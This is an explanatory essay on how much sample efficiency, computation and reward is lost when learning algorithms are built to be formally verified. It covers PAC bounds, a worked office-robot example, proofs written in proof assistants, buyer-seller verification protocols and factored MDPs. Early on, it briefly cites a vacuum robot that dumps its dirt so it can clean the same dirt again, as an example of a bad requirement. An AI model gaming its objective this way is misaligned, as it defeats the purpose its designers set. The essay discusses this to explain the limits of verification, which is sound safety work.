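# How much efficiency is lost when learning algorithms are built to be verified

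## What it means to verify a learner, and what it can cost

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Engineers already use it where failure would have serious consequences. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes its use on aircraft software, where one tool checks programs of a few million lines for run-time errors with very few false alarms. Formal verification is harder to apply to machine learning, because nobody writes down how a learned system should behave at each step. An algorithm extracts the behaviour from data and usually stores it in a neural network, as a long list of numbers. One remedy is built-in structure, a restriction the designer sets before training on what the learner can represent or do. The structure may be a vocabulary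 of objects and relations, a partly written program, or a requirement that the finished rule of behaviour be a decision tree. This makes proofs easier. The open question is how many extra training examples and how much extra computation the restriction requires, how much it reduces final performance, and whether it sometimes saves examples instead.

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, trace the difficulty of verification to the environment in which the system acts. A proof about ordinary software refers to a fixed machine whose workings the prover knows, but a robot acts in an environment its designer only partly knows, which is also a reason to use a learning algorithm. Statistical learning theory offers guarantees for learners, but they mostly cover simple settings and even then need "prohibitively large sample sizes"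 to be meaningful. Russell and colleagues mention partial programs, in which a designer writes some of the agent's behaviour and leaves the rest to learning, as one way to constrain what a learner can do. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, a longer companion document from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, gives the same explanation and adds that formal verification might be the best method in the long run but too expensive for the teams closest to building superintelligence when they need it.

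A proof about an agent shows that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the agent's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) writes this as E, M ⊨ P, where E is the environment, M is the system and P is the property. Russell and colleagues point out that a verified agent can still go wrong, because the assumptions may be false in the real world or the requirements may be bad. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner with the goal of cleaning up as much dirt as possible can meet it by dumping its container and cleaning up the same dirt again. No proof can rule out a bad requirement, because "desirable" has no formal definition to check the requirement against.

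### A worked example

Most of the evidence on lost efficiency comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Researchers usually model the task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, and a reward for each step. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The return is the sum of rewards over a run, and the value of a policy is its average return.

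*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) illustrates specifications with a robot in an office building. A smaller building is enough to illustrate all the definitions. Five rooms form a ring: storage room, conference room, second office, break room, first office, and back to storage. The robot starts in storage and takes ten steps. At each step it moves clockwise, moves anticlockwise or stays put, and it earns one point if the step ends in the second office. The conference room is either occupied or free for the whole run, with equal probability, and a sensor shows which. There are therefore ten states (five rooms, occupied or free) and three actions. The short route, through the conference room, reaches the second office on step two, for a return of 9. The long route reaches it on step three, for a return of 8.

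The specification is that the robot must never be in an occupied conference room. In linear temporal logic, a standard language for statements about sequences of states, this is □(occupied ⇒ ¬conference), where □ means "at every step". Without this requirement, the best policy always takes the short way and has a value of 9. The best policy that meets the specification takes the short way when the room is free and the long way when it is occupied, and has a value of 8.5.

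Sample complexity is the number of training examples, or steps in the environment, that a learner needs to reach a stated performance. The usual way to state the performance is the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, defines it so: with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm outputs a policy whose value lies within ε of the best possible. For a task with S states, A actions and H steps per episode (one run from start to finish), the necessary number of episodes grows as

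SAH³/ε²

if one leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The rate, which comes from *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023), is tight: some algorithm achieves it, and none can beat it on the hardest tasks of that size. For the ring, with a tolerance of one point, it gives 10 × 3 × 1,000 = 30,000 episodes. A tolerance of a tenth of a point raises that to 3 million. Now suppose the sensors also report ten irrelevant yes-or-no facts, such as which lights are on. Each fact doubles the number of states, and the 30,000 episodes become about 31 million. These are worst-case figures. A learner that knew in advance that every move succeeds could map the five rooms in a handful of runs, but that knowledge would itself be built-in structure.

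The example also shows that a PAC guarantee about reward does not replace verification, because tightening the guarantee can make a violation more certain. With a tolerance of one point, the learner may return a policy that always crosses the conference room during meetings or one that always goes the long way. With a tolerance of 0.1 points, it must return a policy worth at least 8.9, and every such policy crosses the room in at least 80% of the runs in which people are using it. Defining success by the specification as well as the reward fixes this problem. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) extends the PAC definition from rewards to objectives of any kind, including logical ones.

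Published papers define sample complexity in different ways. *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts the samples an algorithm draws before it stops and outputs a final policy. An older definition by Sham Kakade, described in *Directed Exploration in PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018), counts the steps on which the agent performs more than ε below the optimum, however long it runs. An agent that gathers a lot of data while already performing near the optimum would therefore have a high sample complexity under the first definition and a low one under the second.

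### Code, training run and policy

"Verifying a learner" can mean proving something about the algorithm, about one run of it, or about the policy that comes out.

A proof about the algorithm covers its mathematics and its code. The PAC theorem above is part of the mathematics. Showing that a particular program implements the algorithm is a separate task, close to ordinary software verification. The proof holds for every run, but it guarantees only what the theorem states. In the ring, a correct implementation of a correct algorithm would still produce a policy that walks through meetings, because doing so is rewarded.

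A proof about the training run might establish that the developer used the stated data and procedure, or that the agent followed the specification while exploring. Interactive proofs, in which a checker questions a more powerful prover, are one way to verify the data and procedure. Urban and Miné found few methods for verifying training or data preparation. They also note that training is highly non-deterministic, which conflicts with the predictability and traceability that safety-critical industries require.

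Most verification research concerns the finished policy. A proof about that policy holds however the policy was produced, even if the training code had bugs, but it no longer applies once the policy changes. Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017) identifies future changes to the learner, as new data arrives, as an underexplored challenge. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, separate step-wise properties, which concern a single decision, from multi-step properties, which concern whole trajectories. A policy can be robust at every step and still drift into danger as small errors accumulate. "In storage, with the conference room occupied, do not move clockwise" is a step-wise property. "Never enter an occupied conference room, from any starting point" is multi-step, and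 proving it requires a model of the building as well as the policy.

### Four costs

Researchers report the need for extra samples more readily than any other loss of efficiency. On a physical robot it can also be the most serious loss, since each sample takes time and causes some wear.

*Incremental Model-based Learners With Formal Learning-Time Guarantees* (2012) distinguishes the amount of experience an algorithm needs from its training computation, the number of operations it performs per step of experience. An algorithm can learn from very few steps because it plans at length after each one. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how hard experience is to obtain compared with processor time.

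Verification also requires computation of its own. For the ring, with the policy stored as a table, a checker need only read the entries for the occupied states. If the policy is a neural network that takes in camera images, the checker has to account for every image the camera might produce. For common types of network this problem is NP-hard, and the worst-case time for an exact answer grows exponentially with the size of the network. Urban and Miné reported in 2021 that Reluplex, an early verifier, took several hours on small networks that prototype collision-avoidance advice for unmanned aircraft, and more than two days in one case. Its successor, Marabou, finished each benchmark in that set within an hour. Even these proofs generally apply to exact arithmetic and ignore the rounding that real computers do. If verification computation were the only concern, structured models such as decision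 trees would be preferable. They are so much easier to verify that researchers at first neglected them as uninteresting.

Lost reward is the difference in value between the policy one gets and the policy one could have had. It has two sources: the specification, and any structure imposed on the policy to make the proof simpler. In the ring, the specification lowers the best achievable value from 9 to 8.5, so any method that respects it loses at least half a point. If the designer also simplifies the proof by allowing only policies that ignore the occupancy sensor, the best safe policy always takes the long way, which lowers the value by another half point, to 8.

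Methods often shift work from one part of a system to another. Some designers attach a safety certificate to a learned policy, a mathematical function that marks out a safe region, and block any action that would leave that region. The policy can then be as complicated as the designers want. But when the certificate is a learned neural network, somebody has to verify that network, and Marzari and colleagues conclude that such methods shift the burden of verification without removing it.

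### What a fair comparison requires

The most common way to overstate a structured learner's efficiency is to leave out the knowledge its designer supplied. In the ring with ten irrelevant lights, a learner told to ignore the lights needs about 30,000 episodes by the formula, against 31 million for a learner told nothing. A fair comparison gives an unstructured learner the same advice, here by deleting the ten inputs, and the thousandfold saving then disappears. The designer may also have learned that the lights were irrelevant by watching earlier robots, in which case the 30,000 episodes leave out the samples those robots collected. Demonstrations, a ready-made simulator, and a hand-written list of the objects in a scene are also supplied knowledge and should be counted the same way. If the unstructured learner has no way to use the knowledge, the structured method deserves credit for using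 it, but the comparison should still state what was supplied.

An estimate of the efficiency lost to verification should also include design effort. Mohan, Zhang and Lindauer (2023), in *Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that architectures built by hand around a problem's structure take considerable manual tuning and experimentation. The final design's learning curve leaves out the samples and computation used on discarded designs. Verified software in general has a much higher overhead than unverified software, according to the Future of Life Institute, and much of that is people's time.

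Both learners should also have to meet the same specification. In the ring example, comparing an unconstrained policy with a value of 9 to a structured safe one with a value of 8 attributes the full one-point loss to the structure, which causes only half of it. The guarantees need to match as well. A proof that covers every input in a region is stronger than an estimate that violations are rare, so a method that provides only the estimate is not necessarily more efficient because it finishes sooner.

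Finally, some of the test tasks should break the designer's assumptions. Steier writes that practitioners rarely know the correct structural assumption in advance, so misspecification, a mismatch between the built-in structure and the real task, is normal. He warns that sample bounds for linear models give false confidence when people apply them to arbitrary neural-network features. A benchmark cannot measure the loss from misspecification if its author built both the task and the structure to match it.

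### Why researchers add structure

Researchers seldom build structure into a learning algorithm in order to verify it. Mohan and colleagues reviewed about a decade of work on structure in deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, and sorted it by four aims: sample efficiency, generalisation to new tasks, interpretability and safety. They define structure as knowledge about how a problem breaks into parts, beyond what the plain Markov decision process (MDP) contains. Formal proof is not one of the aims, and the closest to it is safety, which means respecting constraints or keeping performance reasonable during learning or use.

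The survey defines sample efficiency formally and measures generalisation as the difference in return between training tasks and test tasks. It gives no metric for interpretability, on the ground that any metric might be subjective. Its tables list published methods under each aim, with few under safety. Of the seven ways of adding structure that it distinguishes, three have no entry under safety, and purpose-built architectures have one. Many methods appear under both efficiency and generalisation, but very few appear under both efficiency and safety. The literature therefore contains a good deal of evidence that structure can save samples and some evidence that it can help with safety, but little that measures both on the same system. The survey acknowledges that exploring safely may reduce sample efficiency. However, its definitions state that added knowledge reduces sample complexity,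 which a test of efficiency loss has to leave open. It also excludes theoretical work, which contains the most precise statements about efficiency loss.

### Two opposed expectations

One might expect the structure that makes a learner verifiable to make it less efficient, because structure restricts what it can learn. A restricted learner may be unable to represent the best policy, and no amount of data will fix that. The history of the field gives this view some support. Manganaris and colleagues cite Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that methods which scale with data and computation tend to outperform methods built around human knowledge. They add that the complexity that makes learned robot policies successful also makes it hard to be confident in them. If that is right, the loss in efficiency from verifiability should grow as unstructured systems get larger and better.

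Building a learner to be verified might instead make it more efficient, because a restriction that makes a proof tractable can also make learning tractable. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) supports this view with a lower bound. In the worst case, a learner needs at least on the order of min{A^H, |Π|, SA}/ε² samples, where |Π| is the number of policies under consideration. Efficient learning is therefore impossible in general unless one of those three quantities is small, and a designer who allows only eight candidate policies keeps |Π| small. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* covers methods that use formal specifications to speed up learning. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists correct-by-construction design, in which a system is built to meet its specification from the start, as one of the field's five main challenges.

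The formulas in Steier's survey suggest that either expectation can hold for the same kind of structure. If rewards and transitions are linear in d known features, one algorithm needs on the order of d³H⁴/ε² episodes. This number doesn't depend on the number of states, but it grows with H⁴ instead of H³. In the plain ring, which has 30 combinations of state and action, it is smaller than SAH³/ε² only if a single feature describes all the rewards and transitions. With the ten lights added, it is smaller for up to fourteen features.

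## Checking the learning algorithm itself

A developer can prove something about the learning code, the quality of the finished model, or the training run without restricting which hypotheses the learner can represent. Such proofs therefore need not raise the learner's sample complexity or lower its final performance. They do require people's time, slower arithmetic and, when a buyer checks a seller's model, much more data on the seller's side.

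### Gradient code

Most neural networks learn by gradient descent. The program computes a gradient, which shows how a small change to each weight would affect the error, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Mistakes in gradient code are hard to notice because noisy data or a badly chosen model can produce the same symptoms. *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (Selsam, Liang and Dill, 2017) presents Certigrad, a system built to rule out such mistakes. Certigrad is written in Lean, a proof assistant that combines a programming language, a language for stating theorems and a small program that checks every step of a proof.

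Certigrad handles models that draw random numbers as they run, so each run gives only a noisy sample of the gradient. Its main theorem is that these samples are right on average:

E[bprop(g, θ, X)] = ∇ E[cost(g, X)]

Here g is the model, θ is its parameters, X is the values computed during a run, bprop is the gradient code, and cost is the error that training is meant to reduce. The theorem holds for every model that meets certain preconditions, mainly that the necessary derivatives and integrals exist. When Selsam and colleagues wrote a faster version of bprop, they made two mistakes in a short piece of code, and they found both when they tried to prove the code correct.

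The theorem is about infinitely precise real numbers, but the running program uses floating-point numbers, which it rounds. Certigrad also uses Eigen, an unverified library, for matrix arithmetic, and the proof assumes that Eigen is correct. Selsam and colleagues took standard facts of calculus as axioms, and a single false axiom could make the whole proof worthless. For example, one can derive 0 = 1 from the axiom x/x = 1 if it omits the condition that x is not zero.

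The proof adds nothing to the running time, because Lean checks it once, during development. Selsam and colleagues trained a small image model on handwritten digits with Certigrad and with TensorFlow, a standard unverified system, using two processor cores for each. The error fell at the same rate in both, and Certigrad took 7% longer per pass through the data. Verification therefore needed no extra samples and very little extra computation, at least for a small model on ordinary processors. Selsam and colleagues report that the method substantially increased their overall workload, although it made the work less mentally demanding.

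Later work has narrowed some of Certigrad's assumptions. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar gradient theorem for a wide range of networks and adds an explicit model of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. The proof does not cover the code that runs on graphics processors, where most large-scale training takes place.

Certigrad's theorem also holds when the developer chooses a cost that rewards bad behaviour, in which case training will pursue that behaviour without bugs.

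### Convergence of reinforcement learning

For reinforcement learning, the natural theorem to prove is that the algorithm converges to an optimal policy. Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues (2020) proved this for two classic algorithms, value iteration and policy iteration, using the proof assistant Coq in *CertRL*. They point out that methods that formally constrain reinforcement learning usually assume the learning code is correct.

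Value iteration keeps an estimate V(s) of how much reward an agent can collect from each state s, and repeatedly replaces it with

max over a of Σ T(s, a, s′) (R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)),

where the sum runs over next states s′, T is the probability of reaching s′, R is the reward, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Each round shrinks the largest error in the estimates by at least a factor of γ, so the estimates approach the true values whatever the starting point. The proof covers any Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions. However, it assumes that the algorithm already knows T and R. There is nothing to explore and nothing to sample, so the theorem concerns planning more than learning.

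CertRL doesn't supply an efficient program. *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2022) does, using a proof assistant called Isabelle/HOL, and compares the verified programs with ordinary ones on 47 planning problems, with a limit of four hours for each. PRISM, an established unverified tool, solved 35 of them by value iteration. The verified program solved 41 with floating-point numbers but only 24 with exact fractions, and only the exact version keeps the formal guarantee. The fractions get longer with every round, which makes each round slower than the last. (The lead over PRISM is weak evidence that verified code is fast, since PRISM's designers optimised it for a different way of representing problems.)

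Most of this loss is avoidable. In another test, a fast unverified program found approximate values, and the verified program then ran one final exact round to certify them. The better version of this combination solved 40 problems with the full guarantee. It works because checking an answer takes much less computation than finding one. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2024), in *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration*, use the same approach for a more complicated planning algorithm. They verify all of it except the solver for linear programs, a standard kind of optimisation problem, and use a verified checker on that solver's answers. They also had to correct what they took to be an oversight in the published algorithm. The 2022 work similarly closed a gap in a textbook proof and changed the last step of one algorithm to prove its guarantee.

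Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, moved from planning to learning by proving in Lean that Q-learning converges. Q-learning does not know the transition probabilities. It keeps a table q(s, a) of estimated values for each action in each state, and after every step it updates one entry:

q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α (r + γ max q(s′, b) − q(s, a)),

where r is the reward just received, the maximum is over the actions b available in the next state s′, and α is a step size that shrinks over time. Zhang's theorem is that, with probability 1, the table converges to the true optimal values. Zhang also proved convergence for linear temporal-difference learning, which estimates the value of a fixed policy from a set of features.

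The Q-learning theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and an agent that follows one fixed policy while it learns. Under that policy, the agent must be able to get from any state and action to any other, without being locked into a regular cycle. The step size at time t must be 1/(t + 2)^ν, with ν between 2/3 and 1. Zhang attributes this range to the proof technique. In practice, agents usually change their behaviour as they learn, and Zhang expects that covering this case would require major changes to the framework. Because the theorem uses exact real numbers, it applies to the mathematics of Q-learning and not to an executable program.

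The theorem also gives no rate of convergence, so an algorithm that needed 30,000 episodes and one that needed 30 billion would both satisfy it. Zhang considers adding rates a straightforward extension, but without them the theorem can't be used to tell whether a learner is sample-efficient.

Convergence does not imply safety either. If the occupancy in the ring example occasionally changed at random, and the robot explored by moving at random, Zhang's theorem would apply, and Q-learning would provably converge to the values of the unsafe policy.

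### How AI has changed the labour

Writing formal proofs used to be slow expert work. Zhang finished the Q-learning project in three months of part-time work, starting with no knowledge of Lean, and credits language models with making this possible. Zhang used them to learn Lean, search its library for useful results and prove some small lemmas, but still had to do the hard parts. One equation about conditional probabilities, which a mathematician would accept at a glance, took about 1,000 lines to prove, a tenth of the project. In November 2025 Zhang judged that language models could not yet reliably translate theorems from ordinary language into formal statements or design a framework that others could extend.

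That judgement was soon out of date. In February 2026, *AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026) presented about 30,000 lines of Lean covering much of the mathematics that researchers use to bound the number of samples a learner needs. People planned the proofs and split them into lemmas, and the coding agent Claude Code wrote the formal proofs, in about 500 hours of supervised work. Unlike Certigrad, the project added no axioms of its own. By June, *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) reported 59,340 lines from an automated pipeline that was active for 215 to 270 hours. That is about 220 to 280 lines an hour, compared with about 60 for the supervised project, though line counts are a crude measure because agents can write long-winded proofs.

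Agents now also translate the statements. By July 2026, *EconCSLib* (2026) contained formal versions of 24 papers on economics and computation, 20 of them complete, in almost a million lines. In November, *Paper2Lean* (2026) described agents that formalised 20 papers on optimisation, the branch of mathematics behind most training algorithms. Formal proofs have also begun to appear alongside new algorithms. *An Efficient Minimax-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial m-Set Bandits* (2026) presents a learner that repeatedly chooses m options from a list, with a Lean formalisation produced using GPT-6 Astra.

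Checking that the formal theorem means what its author intended still takes a lot of effort. Lean can check that a proof establishes a statement, but not whether the statement leaves out a condition or defines "optimal" wrongly. In the EconCSLib project, a language model had rated the translations as faithful, but people had not finished checking them. Paper2Lean used expert reviewers for this check. Some authors also run their proofs through Comparator, a tool for judging Lean proofs. *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning* (2026) describes it as the strictest standard in use for AI-assisted work.

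One objection to verifying learning code is that it takes too many expert hours. Agents that write proofs quickly weaken that objection, but they don't change what the theorems establish. For example, a proof that Q-learning converges establishes only convergence, even if an agent can write it in a day.

### Checking a seller's model

A buyer may care more about how good the resulting model is than about the seller's code. *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) gives the example of a seller who offers a model for $1 million. The buyer tests it on some data and finds that it is 80% accurate. That is a good result if the best possible accuracy is 81%, but a bad one if it is 99%. The buyer could find out which by collecting data and training a model, but would then have no reason to buy one.

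*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) proposed a solution called PAC verification. The buyer and seller agree on a class H of hypotheses as a benchmark. The loss of a model is the probability that it mislabels a random example, and L(H) is the lowest loss that any hypothesis in H achieves. The two sides exchange messages, and the buyer then accepts a model or rejects the deal. If the seller is honest, then with probability at least 1 − δ the buyer must accept a model whose loss is at most L(H) + ε. If the seller is dishonest, even with unlimited computing power, the probability that the buyer accepts a worse model must be at most δ.

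If some hypothesis in H is known to be perfect, the buyer can test the model on about 1/ε² examples, however complicated H is. If no hypothesis is perfect, the buyer can still measure the model's own loss with few examples, but has no direct way to measure L(H).

The number of samples needed to learn depends on the VC dimension of H. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling those points 0 or 1, some hypothesis in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, thresholds label everything to the left of some cut 0 and everything to the right 1. A threshold can give a single point either label, but no threshold can label the left-hand point of a pair 1 and the right-hand point 0, so the class of thresholds has VC dimension 1. If a line is divided into d segments, each with its own cut, the VC dimension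 is d. Learning a class with VC dimension d takes on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² samples.

Goldwasser and colleagues worked out a protocol for this class of multiple thresholds. It relies on a certificate of loss, which is evidence that every hypothesis in the class must make many mistakes. Suppose that in one segment, 5% of all examples have label 1 and lie to the left of a point a, while another 5% have label 0 and lie to the right of a point b, with a no further right than b. Any cut that labels even one example in the left-hand group correctly gets the entire right-hand group wrong. Every threshold therefore has a loss of at least 5%. The protocol has five steps:

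1. The seller learns a model whose loss is within ε/6 of the best in the class.
2. For each of the d segments, the seller finds two such groups and estimates their weight, meaning the share of all examples in each group. The d weights add up to ℓ, the loss that the certificate claims no hypothesis can avoid.
3. The seller sends the buyer the model, the certificate and ℓ.
4. The buyer estimates the model's loss from about log(1/δ)/ε² fresh samples, and rejects the model if the estimate is above 2ℓ + ε/3.
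5. The buyer sorts further samples into 2d + 1 bins, two for each segment and one for everything else, and rejects the model if the results do not fit the weights in the certificate.

Step 5 is where the protocol saves samples. Estimating the weights of d bins from scratch takes a number of samples roughly proportional to d, but testing whether they match a given list takes a number proportional to √d. The protocol's weakness is the factor of 2 in step 4. This kind of certificate may account for only half of the unavoidable loss, so the buyer learns only that the model's loss is at most 2L(H) + ε. If the best hypothesis is wrong 10% of the time, the buyer's model may be wrong slightly more than 20% of the time.

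In *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, Mutreja and Shafer (2026) remove the factor of 2 for a related class, in which each hypothesis assigns the label 1 to d intervals of a line and 0 to the rest. The seller divides the line into about d/ε pieces of equal weight and sends a summary of how the examples and labels are distributed among them. The buyer tests the summary against fresh samples. An accurate summary contains enough information to find a nearly optimal hypothesis.

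They also prove that, for every class with VC dimension d, the buyer in any such protocol needs at least on the order of √d/ε² samples, even if the seller knows the distribution perfectly. To verify models, the buyer must be able to tell apart two possible distributions on d points that the class shatters. In one, the labels are coin flips, so no hypothesis has a loss below 1/2. In the other, each label is slightly more likely to match a hidden pattern, and the best hypothesis has a loss of 1/2 − ε. Telling the two apart takes about √d/ε² samples.

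For a VC dimension of 10,000, learning takes on the order of 10,000/ε² samples and verification takes at least 100/ε², so verifying instead of learning can reduce the number of samples a buyer needs by at most a factor of about 100. The known protocols reduce it by less. The table gives figures for ε = 0.1, leaving out constant factors and the dependence on δ.

| Who draws the samples | Growth | Samples |
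|---|---|---|
| Learner without help | d/ε² | 1 million |
| Any buyer, at least | √d/ε² | 10,000 |
| Buyer, interval protocol | √d/ε^2.5 | 32,000 |
| Seller, interval protocol | d²/ε⁴ | 1 trillion |
| Buyer, multiple-threshold protocol | √d log d/ε⁶ | 920 million |

With the interval protocol, the buyer needs about a thirtieth as many samples as a learner. At ε = 0.01 the saving falls to a factor of ten. The bound for the original protocol is larger than the number of samples needed for learning, because that protocol saves samples only when d is enormous or ε is large. The seller may need a million times as many samples to provide the proof as to learn the model. These are upper bounds, and a better protocol or analysis might reduce them, but for now PAC verification shifts the burden of collecting data to the seller and greatly increases the total number of samples. That could make sense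 for a seller with cheap data and many buyers, but much less so for a robotics company whose machines wear down with every sample.

Goldwasser and colleagues construct a class for which a buyer who insists on a model from the class needs as many samples as a learner, up to a logarithmic factor. For other classes, the buyer can use data that is easier to get. One protocol covers Fourier-sparse functions, a broad class that includes decision trees. The seller can ask for the correct label of any input, while the buyer sees only random examples. The buyer sends the seller a list of inputs to look up, including some whose labels the buyer already knows, to catch a seller who lies. Without a seller's help, learning this class from random examples is widely believed to be computationally infeasible. The guarantee assumes that all inputs are equally likely.

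Each of these protocols depends on the details of its benchmark class, and none of the classes resembles a modern neural network. Mutreja and Shafer partly address this by using a particular algorithm as the benchmark instead of a class. The buyer checks that the model is about as good as the one that algorithm would have produced. Their protocol works for algorithms that use the data only through certain statistical averages, and it saves samples when those averages divide the data into few enough groups.

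PAC verification establishes that a model does well on average over a fixed distribution of examples. Suppose the ring robot's owner buys an occupancy detector and verifies that its error rate is within 1% of the best possible. The detector may still report an occupied room as free once in a hundred readings, and these mistakes may all happen during the same kind of meeting. The guarantee no longer applies if the robot moves to another building, where the distribution is different. A low error rate on single predictions also does not establish anything about what a policy does over a sequence of steps.

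### Proving that a training run took place

Cryptographic protocols for delegated computation let a checker confirm that a given program produced a given output from a given input, without rerunning the program. In training, the input would be the dataset and the initial weights, and the output would be the final weights. A regulator could use such a proof to check that a developer had followed a declared procedure, and the method could apply to any kind of learner.

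The main obstacle has been the amount of computation required. Goldwasser and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the best general-purpose protocols were not yet efficient enough for intensive machine learning. They also explain why a buyer would need more than such a proof, even an efficient one. The training data may be skewed, which a protocol that checks only the computation would not detect. Even with good data and flawless execution, training can get stuck and produce a poor model. PAC verification would reject that model, even though the seller could correctly prove that it was trained as promised.

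A valid proof that a policy came from running Q-learning on a particular log of experience, with the declared rewards and step sizes, also would not show that those rewards lead to safe behaviour.

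## Why built-in structure can save samples and still cost computation

Proofs about learning code or a training run leave the learner free to represent anything. Built-in structure takes away some of that freedom, which changes two kinds of error in opposite directions. Approximation error is the loss that remains because the restricted class contains no policy as good as the best one overall. Estimation error is the further loss that arises because the learner has too little data to find the best policy in its class. If π* is the best policy overall, π_C is the best policy in the class C, and π̂ is the policy the learner returns, then

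V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V(π_C)] + [V(π_C) − V(π̂)],

where V is the value of a policy. The first bracket is the approximation error and the second is the estimation error.

In the ring example, if only policies that ignore the occupancy sensor are allowed, the best safe policy scores half a point lower, however many episodes the robot completes. But the learner then has to distinguish only five states instead of ten, so the formula SAH³/ε² gives 15,000 episodes instead of 30,000.

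In ordinary prediction from labelled examples, if a weighted sum of d features can predict every label to within η, the average squared error after n examples is on the order of d/n + η² (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019, *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*). More data reduces only the first term, the estimation error. With 20 features and η = 0.1, the two terms are equal at 2,000 examples, and more data can then at most halve the error. Extra features might reduce η, but they would increase d.

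Neither kind of error includes the computation needed to find π̂. Even when a restriction reduces the number of samples a learner needs, finding π̂ can still take more computation than any machine could complete.

### Learning without structure

R-MAX is a useful baseline because it is simple and has a guarantee for any finite Markov decision process. *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) describes an agent that keeps a model of the whole task, with one entry for each action in each state. The agent starts by marking every entry "unknown". In the model, an unknown action leads to an imaginary state that gives the maximum reward forever. The agent computes the best plan for the next H steps in this model, follows it and records where each action leads. Once it has tried an action in a state often enough, it marks the entry "known", replaces the invented probabilities with the observed frequencies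 and plans again.

This optimism makes the agent explore without a separate exploration rule. If an unknown entry is within reach, the agent tends to plan a route to it. A plan that stays among known entries is close to optimal because the model is accurate there. In each stretch of H steps, the agent therefore either earns nearly the best possible reward or has a good chance of adding data about an unknown entry. Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, R-MAX reaches near-optimal average reward within a number of steps that is polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, H, 1/ε and 1/δ.

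A polynomial bound can still be very large. In the proof, an entry becomes known after at least (4SH·R_max/ε)³ visits, where R_max is the largest possible reward. For the ring, with a tolerance of 0.1 points per step, that is 64 billion visits for each of the 30 entries. Most of this is due to the looseness of the proof, since the best current rate for the whole task is about 30,000 episodes. R-MAX also has no way to represent forbidden actions, so its optimistic exploration would send the robot into occupied conference rooms.

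Better algorithms can't remove the dependence on the number of states, since SAH³/ε² is also a lower bound. *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (Osband and Van Roy, 2014) cites a similar limit on regret, the total reward an agent loses over T steps compared with an optimal policy. Any algorithm that applies to every Markov decision process has regret of at least order √(SAT) on some task.

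### Factored tasks

In a factored Markov decision process, a state is a list of variables, and the next value of each variable depends on only a few of them, called its parents. Kearns and Koller, in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, give the example of a robot whose next location depends on its position, velocity and orientation, but not on what it is carrying. The probability of a complete next state s′ is a product with one factor for each variable:

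P(s′ | s, a) = ∏ Pᵢ(s′ᵢ | parents of variable i, a)

*Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) uses the classic example of an administrator who looks after several machines, each of which is either working or broken. Suppose there are 20 machines, and the next condition of each depends on its own condition and that of two neighbours. The system has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states, but each machine needs a table of only 2³ = 8 entries per action, so 160 entries per action describe all the transitions.

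Suppose also that 100 observations are enough to fill an entry. A learner that ignores the structure needs 100 visits to every state, or about 105 million visits for each action. A factored learner needs at least 800 transitions, because each of its 20 tables has eight entries and each transition adds one observation to every table.

| Machines | States | Visits per action without structure | Table entries per action | Transitions per action with structure, at least |
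|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 102,400 | 80 | 800 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 105 million | 160 | 800 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.3 × 10³² | 800 | 800 |

The figure of 800 is a minimum because some combinations of parents are rare. If each machine is broken 1% of the time, independently of the others, all three machines in a given group are broken at once in one transition in a million. Collecting 100 observations of that entry would take about 100 million transitions, unless the agent could cause that combination. A learner that only needs a high average reward can ignore that entry, but a proof that the network never reaches some bad state may depend on it.

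Osband and Van Roy proved regret bounds for two algorithms that receive the list of parents in advance. One draws a model at random from those that fit the data, giving more weight to more plausible models, and follows the best policy for that model for an episode. The other uses the most favourable model that is consistent with the data. For m variables with K possible values each, J combinations of parent values and episodes of H steps, the regret of both is at most on the order of

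H m √(JKT),

leaving out logarithmic factors.

For the 20 machines, with two actions and episodes of ten steps, J is 16 if the action counts as a fourth parent. If the reward per step is at most one, an agent can't lose more than T, so the bound is informative only once it falls below T, which happens after about 1.3 million steps. The best rate for unstructured tasks, which Steier also states as a regret bound, falls below T after about 210 million steps. By this measure, the structure reduces the experience needed by a factor of about 160. Each additional machine doubles the unstructured figure but adds only about 10% to the factored one.

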